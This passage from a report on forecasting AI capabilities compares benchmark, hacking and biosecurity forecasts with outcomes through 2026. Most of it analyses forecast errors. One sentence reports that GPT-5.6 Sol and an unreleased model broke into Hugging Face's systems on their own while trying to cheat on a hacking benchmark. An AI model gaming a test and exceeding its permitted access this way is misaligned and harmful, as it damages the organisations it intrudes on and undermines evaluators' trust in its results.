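| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method used release date to predict the principal component, then used that to predict the benchmark score. Predicting Elo from compute, and then the benchmark score from Elo, was much worse than using no general score. The exact ranking of the methods is uncertain because each group contained few frontier models and some test periods lasted only two months. These limits also mean that the backtest shows little about how errors grow over a year or more.

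In a separate test, the researchers supplied each new model's actual general score, so that only step 3 could introduce error. The typical error was still 6.8 points with the principal component and 8.0 with Elo. These figures cover all models rather than just the frontier, so they aren't strictly comparable with the table, but they suggest that even a perfect forecast of the general score would have removed only a small part of the error.

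### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for their real forecasts, although it came second in the backtest, because almost every frontier model had a public rating. They chose three benchmarks for AI agents: SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software bugs to fix; Cybench, which has 40 hacking challenges from professional-level competitions; and RE-Bench, which has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research.

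The paper makes separate forecasts for two levels of elicitation. The low-elicitation forecast uses results from 17 models, each given the same simple set of tools and at most 50 messages per task. The high-elicitation forecast adds the best results from public leaderboards, where developers had often tuned their tools and prompts to the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with the simple tools and 62 percent in the best public system. That gap is three times the typical error of the Elo method, and a forecaster who compares a low-elicitation forecast with a high-elicitation result would mistake it for progress.

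The forecasts for January 2026 and the best results that developers had reported by then were:

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 81% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |

Both results are for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The Cybench score comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model. The SWE-bench Verified score comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, which gives Opus 4.5 80.9 percent, just ahead of GPT-5.2 at 80.0. Epoch AI lists a slightly lower 77 percent for Opus 4.5.

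These results should be compared with the high-elicitation forecasts. They can't test the low-elicitation forecasts, which assume simple tools. For Cybench, Anthropic gave the model a standard set of professional hacking tools and measured its average success rate on single attempts, so retries don't raise the score. For SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's published settings for Opus 4.6 include the maximum reasoning effort.

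On this comparison, the forecast was 6 points too high for software engineering and 16 points too low for hacking. The size of the hacking error is uncertain because Anthropic left out one of the 40 challenges for Opus 4.5 and three for Opus 4.6, and its later document gives Opus 4.5 a score of 79 percent instead of 82. If the 79 percent refers to the smaller set of 37 challenges and Opus 4.5 would have failed the other three, its score on all 40 would be 73 percent, and the forecast would still be 7 points too low.

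The opposite signs of the errors matter more than their sizes. Both forecasts used the same line for Elo ratings over time. If the only mistake had been in how fast general ability grew, both forecasts would have been too low or both too high. Correcting the general score could not have fixed both forecasts, so at least one of the curves that convert Elo into a benchmark score must have been wrong.

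Both errors have plausible explanations. Pimpale and colleagues noted at the time that developers had put much less effort into getting good results on Cybench, so the "high" forecast for hacking probably started from results that were easy to improve. On SWE-bench Verified, flawed problems may hold scores down a little. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10 percent of the problems are flawed, but doubts that this explains a score as low as 81.

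Human forecasters made almost the same mistakes. Epoch AI's article reports on a survey in which 421 people, many of them fairly junior AI professionals, predicted the best scores at the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

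The mean error was 10 points, about what one would expect from Pimpale and colleagues' backtest. Respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts often hadn't extended the existing trend, or had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. Some of those who were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified had argued, sensibly, that many companies were training their models to do well on it.

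For forecasts of when a capability will appear, the error in the date matters more than the error in the score. Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when models would reach 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified with high elicitation, and their central estimate was March 2026. The model summary *Claude Opus 4.6* lists a score of 93.9 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. The forecast score was 6 points too high in January, but the forecast date was only about a month too early, because the best score did not change over the winter and then rose 13 points with one model.

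For Cybench, the central estimate was December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Opus 4.6 scored 93 percent in February 2026, ten months before the central date and two months before the interval began. Anthropic left out three challenges. If Opus 4.6 would have failed all three, its score was 86 percent and this onset came somewhat later. The researchers calculated the interval by refitting the curves to random resamples of their data. This captures the uncertainty from having few models, but not the possibility that future models will follow a different curve. They did warn that their method ignored the new reasoning models and might be too cautious.

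The RE-Bench forecast was also too low. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 0.73 for January 2026, where 1 is the level of human experts, and predicted that models would reach that level around December 2026. Epoch AI's article gives a best score of 1.13 at the end of 2025, about a year before the predicted date. Elicitation may explain part of the miss, since they made only a low-elicitation forecast for this benchmark. The 1.13 score also covers only five of the seven problems.

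### Errors in the aggregate itself

A forecaster can also convert general ability into a benchmark score correctly but get the date wrong because general ability grows faster or slower than she expected. This kind of error shifts all her forecasts in the same direction.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast that looked too low in less than two months. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon (the length of task completed half the time) that AI agents would reach on software tasks by the end of the year. The best measured model, Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. The longest time horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra allowed for a recent acceleration and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of more than about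 40.

In February, Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours. Even at the old pace, one more doubling would bring that to 24 hours by about August. By 5 March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative and expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

The new measurement was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 66 hours. The evaluator METR, where Cotra now works, had only 19 tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. Cotra therefore relied partly on other evidence, such as agents that had written a web browser and a compiler.

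Most other forecasters also underestimated progress. In October, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself was more bullish than most, but in August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of only 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The best score was 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

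Todd gives two main reasons. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was an error in forecasting the aggregate trend. He also hadn't appreciated that scores rise along a curve. Going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20 percent, so a forecaster who sees a gain of two points and predicts another two will guess far too low. Forecasters can easily avoid this second mistake by working with logits, as Ruan and colleagues and Pimpale and colleagues do.

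Forecasts about open problems in mathematics contained both kinds of error. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, a set of famous unsolved problems. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this only a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected FrontierMath scores to rise more slowly, and he had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. A perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores would have corrected only the first mistake.

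The prominent forecast *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI advances to superintelligence within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numerical predictions with what happened and found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. With more data, they raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026. A development that the scenario places 12 months after its start would arrive after about 18 months at 65 percent of the pace, or 16 months at 75 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own project, and their first estimate depended on how they grouped the predictions, since averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gave 75 percent.

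This doesn't contradict Todd, because *AI 2027* predicted much faster progress than the forecasts that turned out too slow, and the actual pace fell in between. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

*AI 2027* predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. Pimpale and colleagues' high-elicitation forecast and the survey median were also too high, in a period when forecasts for most other benchmarks were too low. The three forecasts used different methods, so their shared error suggests that the cause was the benchmark rather than the general trend. A forecaster who looked only at SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 might have concluded that AI was behind schedule, just before AI passed 90 percent on Cybench.

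### How large an error to expect

Forecasts of how a single run will continue are very accurate. The *EdgeBench* curves missed the second half of a 12-hour run by less than a point, and the network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* missed by about 2 points within a training run. When forecasting new models a few months ahead, the best two methods in Pimpale and colleagues' backtest missed by 8 to 10 points. About a year ahead, the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench missed by 6 and 16 points, a typical error of about 12. The survey's errors ranged from 1 to 20 points, with a typical error also of about 12.

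The three onset forecasts with known outcomes missed by about 1, 10 and 12 months, a typical error of nine months. Three cases are very few, and one of them compares different levels of elicitation. But in both of the large misses, models reached the level earlier than forecast, which is the dangerous direction.

These figures apply to benchmark totals. A forecast for a single dangerous task has a second error, because the task's threshold may be far from the benchmark's average. If the forecaster knows only that the task resembles a typical question from the benchmark, this error is about 7 months for ARC-AGI and 19 months for WeirdML. If the two errors are independent, the total error is between 11 and 21 months.

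Suppose she expects the onset a year from now and her forecast has the smaller of these errors. If errors follow a bell curve, there is about a one-in-six chance that a model can already do the task or will be able to within a month. The first possibility accounts for most of that chance, so the easiest way to improve the forecast is to test the best models on the task today.

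## Forecasts of hacking ability against what happened

Hacking is the best publicly documented dangerous capability. Tests are easy to repeat because a computer can check whether an attack has worked, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. The Cybench forecast in the previous section was too low, but Cybench only tests separate challenges. Two results in 2026 were closer to what worries governments. In April, for the first time, a model took over a whole simulated company network without human help. By December, two models had done the same to a much better protected network, which a recent predecessor of theirs had never beaten.

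### Claude Mythos Preview and the trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It considered the model so dangerous that it first gave access only to selected partners, including Microsoft and Google, to let them find and fix weaknesses in their software. Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the danger, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched the model on several tests and no catastrophe followed.

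Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence in June. It merged about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a Cyber-ECI, an early version of the hacking score described above, and compared new models with the straight line that scores had followed since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of this trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The trend would have reached Mythos Preview's score in about November 2026, with an interval of July 2026 to May 2027.

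GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of schedule in hacking but about two months behind in general ability. Epoch AI puts it roughly 8 points above GPT-5 on the general index, at about 158, and the general trend line stood at about 160 when it came out on 23 April. A forecaster who relied on its general score would therefore have expected its level of hacking ability about five months later than it arrived. The two-point gap is well within the uncertainty of the general trend, so five months is only a rough figure.

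Hacking ability may still come from general progress. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI increasingly regards it as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy rather than of special training. An index that also covers many other skills can easily understate progress in programming and autonomy.

### Writing attacks and finding weaknesses

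An attacker has to find a weakness in some software and then turn it into a working attack, called an exploit. Most of the benchmarks in the Cyber-ECI test the ability to build exploits, and the jump is clear on those benchmarks. CyScenarioBench, a test by the security firm Irregular, requires models to complete whole attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6 percent of runs and Mythos Preview in 29.2 percent. Mythos Preview's successor, Claude Mythos 5, reached 36.7 percent in June.

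For the first skill, Epoch AI found no benchmark based on source code that the best models hadn't already nearly maxed out. It looked instead at how many weaknesses software makers disclosed. Before the Mythos announcement, 21 notable organisations had never published more than about 490 weaknesses of high or critical severity in a month. Epoch AI counted around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The totals for all organisations, in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), continued to rise until October:

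| Month | High and critical weaknesses disclosed |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1,245 |
| March 2026 | 2,926 |
| May 2026 | 3,247 |
| July 2026 | 5,421 |
| October 2026 | 8,492 |
| November 2026 | 7,995 |

The rise in March came before the announcement, possibly because Anthropic's partners were already using the model. Most of the increase came much later. In May, *The Mythos Hype Index* (Kjoelen, 2026) reported that the predicted surge had still not materialised and that fewer than 200 disclosures credited AI. Disclosures are a slow indicator because a weakness takes time to appear in the public record after someone finds it.

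The counts of weaknesses in the table are also a poor measure of skill, because they depend on how much companies search. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for its partners, offered up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI started a similar effort. If companies had searched six times as much with an older model and found six times as many weaknesses, the table would look about the same. A startup called AISLE also claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview.

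The code library curl provides a small test of this. Other AI tools had reportedly scanned it before Mythos Preview, which found one minor weakness and reported four others that weren't real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. This suggests that the earlier tools were already good, but it doesn't show how Mythos Preview would do on code that nobody had already checked and fixed. Measuring the change in skill would require giving old and new models the same unexamined code and budget.

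Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which weaknesses are serious. That could matter a lot, because people have to check every report. But a forecaster who had asked when models would become good at finding weaknesses may not have been surprised in April, while one who had asked about exploits certainly would have been.

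### Why early comparisons hid the gap

Many of the tests that people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were nearly saturated, with both models scoring close to the maximum. Suppose one model is 8 points better than another on the ECI scale, and a benchmark has a slope of 0.2. If the benchmark's difficulty is halfway between the two models, they score 31 and 69 percent. If the benchmark is so easy that the weaker model scores 95 percent, the stronger one scores 99. The gap shrinks from 38 percentage points to 4, and a few faulty questions could hide it.

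The gap became visible when researchers released harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The highest possible score on even these tests is partly a guess. ExploitGym contains 898 real weaknesses, but estimates that only 60 to 70 percent of them allow the kind of attack that counts as a success. Epoch AI therefore treated 65 percent as a perfect score, and found that this choice didn't affect its results much.

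People were also comparing different versions of the same model. Some had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking, so those who saw no difference between the two companies' models were right about the version they had used. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. A capability can therefore emerge between two versions with the same name, without a new release.

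### The institute's task lengths

AISI measures progress in hacking partly by models' time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50 percent success rate. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that this length rose from under ten minutes at the start of 2023 to over an hour by the middle of 2025, doubling roughly every eight months. AISI called this an upper bound on the doubling time, so progress could have been faster, and warned that the report "should not be read as a forecast".

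In February 2026, AISI estimated internally that the length of tasks AI models could complete with 80 percent success had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from the earlier estimate of eight months. At the new rate, task length grows 5.9-fold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold at the old rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave the new figure in May, but by then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

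The estimate of 4.7 months had looked solid. Leaving out any single model changed it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and similar data on software tasks from the evaluator METR implied 4.2 months. But leaving out models one at a time shows only that no single past model determines the slope, not that the next model will follow the line.

By May, the tests were also too easy. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly because the best models succeed so often without a limit that the length of task they can complete becomes impossible to calculate. An attacker has no reason to accept such a limit, so the measure understates what these models can do.

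### The first completed network

To test whole attacks, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to complete. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed all of them. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

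If every step has the same chance of success and the first failure ends the attempt, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95 percent per step. At that rate, it would finish the whole attack in about 22 percent of attempts, but it finished none of its ten. This could be bad luck, since the chance of no completions in ten attempts at that rate is about 9 percent, or the model may have been unable to get past particular steps. Either way, a forecaster who had seen this record after Opus 4.6 came out in February should have expected a complete attack fairly soon.

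AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier version had failed. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few runs, the difference between the two models on The Last Ones could easily be chance, since 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate from 7 to 65 percent.

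The network had no defenders, and the model already had access to it when each attempt began. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks. Attempts were also cheap. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length attempt cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that got about as far as a Claude model released less than seven months earlier.

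### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier networks contained a deliberate way in for models to find, but this one didn't. As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

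| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. All eleven attempts succeeded, which implies a true success rate of at least 76 percent, with 95 percent confidence, so the change is much larger than the one in April. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

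The test was easier than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start, that no security team was watching, and that the model's safeguards against hacking were off. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had the same head start, these conditions don't explain why only GPT-6 Astra succeeded. But the result doesn't show when a model could first break into such a network without the error.

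A general score would have given almost no sign of the change. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.9 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On an index for coding agents, the scores were 67.0 and 65.1. Another general index might separate the two models more clearly, but a forecaster who used this one would have expected them to do about equally well on Zero Energy.

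Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking tests. The success rate on CyScenarioBench rose from 27 percent for Sol to 59 percent for Astra. On FrontierCyber, a set of tasks on real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy tasks and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the hardest category, "Elite", so Zero Energy isn't the upper limit of difficulty.

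The public had a warning almost four months before AISI published its result, and it came from tests of OpenAI's new model, Astra, rather than from a trend. In August, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for hacking but said it couldn't rule out the next level, "Critical", for the unreleased Astra. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra's release because it couldn't rule out the "Critical" level.

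### What each trend would have predicted

We can extend AISI's trends to calculate what a forecaster would have predicted, though AISI didn't turn them into dated forecasts itself. For The Last Ones, the forecaster would have predicted when models could complete 20-hour tasks 50 percent of the time. AISI put the task length at about one hour in mid-2025, so it had to double 4.3 times to reach 20 hours.

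A separate study by Lyptus Research provides a second starting point. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that task length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that the best models of February 2026 had reached roughly three hours with a limit of two million tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that when one of these models retried its failed tasks with ten million tokens, its task length rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

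Forecasting hacking ability from the two ECI trends requires a threshold. The results for GPT-5.5 provide one in hindsight, because GPT-5.5 completed the network as often as the first version of Mythos Preview did.

| Trend | Predicted first completion | Error |
|---|---|---|
| AISI task length, doubling every 8 months | May 2028 | 25 months late |
| Lyptus task length, 2 million tokens | May 2027 | 13 months late |
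| AISI task length, doubling every 4.7 months | March 2027 | 11 months late |
| Lyptus task length, 10 million tokens | July 2026 | 3 months late |
| Cyber-ECI, threshold taken from GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 3 months late |
| General ECI, threshold taken from GPT-5.5 | February 2026 | 2 months early |

The task-length errors are slightly too large, because 3 successes in 10 is an easier target than 50 percent and AISI's starting figure was a little more than an hour. Still, the token limit alone changes the Lyptus forecast by ten months, though part of that difference may come from giving the model a second try at the tasks it had failed. But AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the network, so a forecast based on two million applied to a much more restricted attacker.

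The general ECI does best in the table, but it has an unfair advantage. Nobody could have known in March that an ECI of about 158 was enough, because no model had completed the network. The Cyber-ECI has the same advantage and a second one, because its benchmarks include AISI's simulated networks and others that were released only after the event. The general trend's small error suggests that general ability grew at an ordinary rate in early 2026, but forecasters did not know how much ability the network required.

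The task-length trend can't be used to forecast a date for the Zero Energy result, because AISI had run out of tasks long enough to extend the trend and reports of the result don't include a human completion time. Forecasting the result from the Artificial Analysis index would have required setting the threshold between 60.9 and 61.2, which is implausibly precise.

CyScenarioBench allows a rough estimate of how far off a forecast might have been. Mythos Preview scored 29.2 percent in April and Mythos 5 scored 36.7 percent in June. A straight line through the logits of these two scores reaches GPT-6 Astra's 59 percent in late November 2026. OpenAI already had a version of Astra in August, so this forecast could be about three and a half months late. However, two points are far too few for a trend, and the August version may have been weaker than the one AISI tested.

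Even the date when a model could first break into Zero Energy is uncertain, because AISI had tested only OpenAI models on it by December. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 27 percent on CyScenarioBench, failed, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 59 percent, succeeded. Mythos 5 scored between them and had existed since June. If it could also have broken in, models had the ability at least five months before AISI's announcement, and every forecast of a later date was further off than it looks.

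### A late date or a missed change

On one reading of this record, forecasters were right about the direction but off by some months on the timing. On the Cyber-ECI, Mythos Preview differed from the forecast by seven months, less than the typical nine-month error in the earlier backtests. AISI had reported fast growth in hacking ability in December 2025, and its estimates of the growth rate kept rising. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned of a transformation in hacking, saying "The timeline is not years, it is months" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

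An incident in July also fits this reading. GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face on their own, while trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark. Epoch AI points out that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already suggested that the best models could do this. The incident also shows that failure on one target is weak evidence about others, since GPT-5.6 Sol, working alone, never got through Zero Energy.

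On the other reading, forecasters failed to foresee a change in what attackers can do, and measuring the error in months understates it. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded against a well-protected network, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. AISI says that the new models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had never seen before in its simulated networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) titled its article on the result *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Knowing that the trend line was only seven months off would be little help to a company that had planned to replace its old systems by the end of 2027.

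The first reading fits April better, because earlier models had already completed half the steps and a forecast that assumed the right token limit would have been about three months late. The second fits December, because none of the trends gave a usable date and the people who built the test were surprised. However, few public results exist from the months between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so some of the apparent suddenness may come from having few models to compare.

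Neither event immediately changed what criminals did. In early November, the NCSC reported a surge in weaknesses found and fixed, but experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that these attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that the attackers relied largely on free hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

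That delay roughly matches the gap between open and closed models. AISI found in July that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Counting from April, an open model as good as Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026. AISI warns that the past gap can't be used to predict how soon open models will repeat such a large jump, but by November the open-weight model GLM 5.3 was building attacks on Firefox.

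## Forecasts of biological misuse ability against what happened

Nobody can safely test whether an AI model would help someone start an epidemic, so researchers use substitutes, mostly written tests and occasionally laboratory trials with harmless materials. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast one result from each type of test. Models matched top virologists on the written test at least five years earlier than the experts expected, but they helped novices in the laboratory far less than expected.

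### The virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. The median forecast was after 2030. The researchers and the biosecurity group SecureBio then measured how well virologists did, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025. METR (2026) reports that o3 also beat 94 percent of virology experts on questions from their own specialties.

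This error is more than twice the largest error in the hacking forecasts, which was 25 months. But the researchers tested the teams of virologists only after the survey, so respondents had to guess how well the teams would do as well as how fast models would improve. A forecaster who predicted models' scores exactly could still have given a date years too late by overestimating the teams.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that models had probably also reached the survey's level for long written answers about biological threats, in addition to its level for the virology test. Most experts had expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

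### Risk estimates based on a test score

The date matters because the experts thought that a model this good would make an epidemic more likely. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without any assumption about AI and then under several. The median expert's estimates included:

| Assumption | Risk in one year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
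| A model matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards are measures by AI companies to stop users from bypassing their models' refusals, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The 0.4 percent figure applies to the influenza scenario, although the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives it straight after the 1.5 percent figure. In the influenza scenario, the safeguards remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

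The experts were about as worried by a high test score as by half of all non-experts being able to make a live virus, even though the second is much closer to an actual epidemic. They may have taken the score as a sign that models would soon be able to help in the laboratory. They may also have worried that a model as good as the best virologists could help trained people, who need less help than novices.

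### The laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site tested whether models help novices do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

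The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models, but no laboratory instruction. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from checked whether it met the criteria for success. Three core tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the participants made a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task:

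| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny amounts of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row is the main result, and it represents only five people without models and four with them, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the order. None of the differences on the core tasks was statistically significant, although the one for growing cells came close.

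Other measures suggest that models helped a little. The group with models grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked, more of its members completed the step. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all five tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

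Help with growing cells could do little to improve the main result, because only 16 percent of the group with models assembled the DNA. The trial was also too small to reliably detect a moderate effect on that result. Its designers had expected 19 percent of people to succeed without models and 40 percent with them. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

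### Forecasts of the trial

Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict them. Their median forecasts for completing all three core tasks were:

| Group | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
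| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups were small, so their exact ranking by accuracy is uncertain.

The trial clearly contradicts the forecast of 27 percent for the group with models, because four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 13 percent. It doesn't contradict the forecast of 12 percent for the group without models, whose range is about 2 to 15 percent.

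The forecasters may also have been less wrong about how much models would help than about how many novices would succeed. Their medians imply that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The virologists greatly overestimated novices' success, but they may have judged the models' contribution quite well. Their medians imply a ratio of only 1.3, close to Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.4 for a typical task.

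Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 percent, the same as the baseline in the first survey. By then, o3 had already reached the level on the virology test that respondents to the first survey expected would raise the risk to 1.5 percent. The two surveys had different respondents and slightly different definitions, but the comparison suggests that the test result worried people less after it happened than when it was hypothetical.

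Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results of the trial and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 percent.

### A test, a skill and a project

A high score on the virology test, success in the laboratory and a completed biological attack have different thresholds. The test measures a model working alone on questions that experts wrote in technical language, while the trial measures a novice working with a model. A novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer, and a higher model score doesn't remove these weaknesses. In the group with models, 40 percent of participants never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

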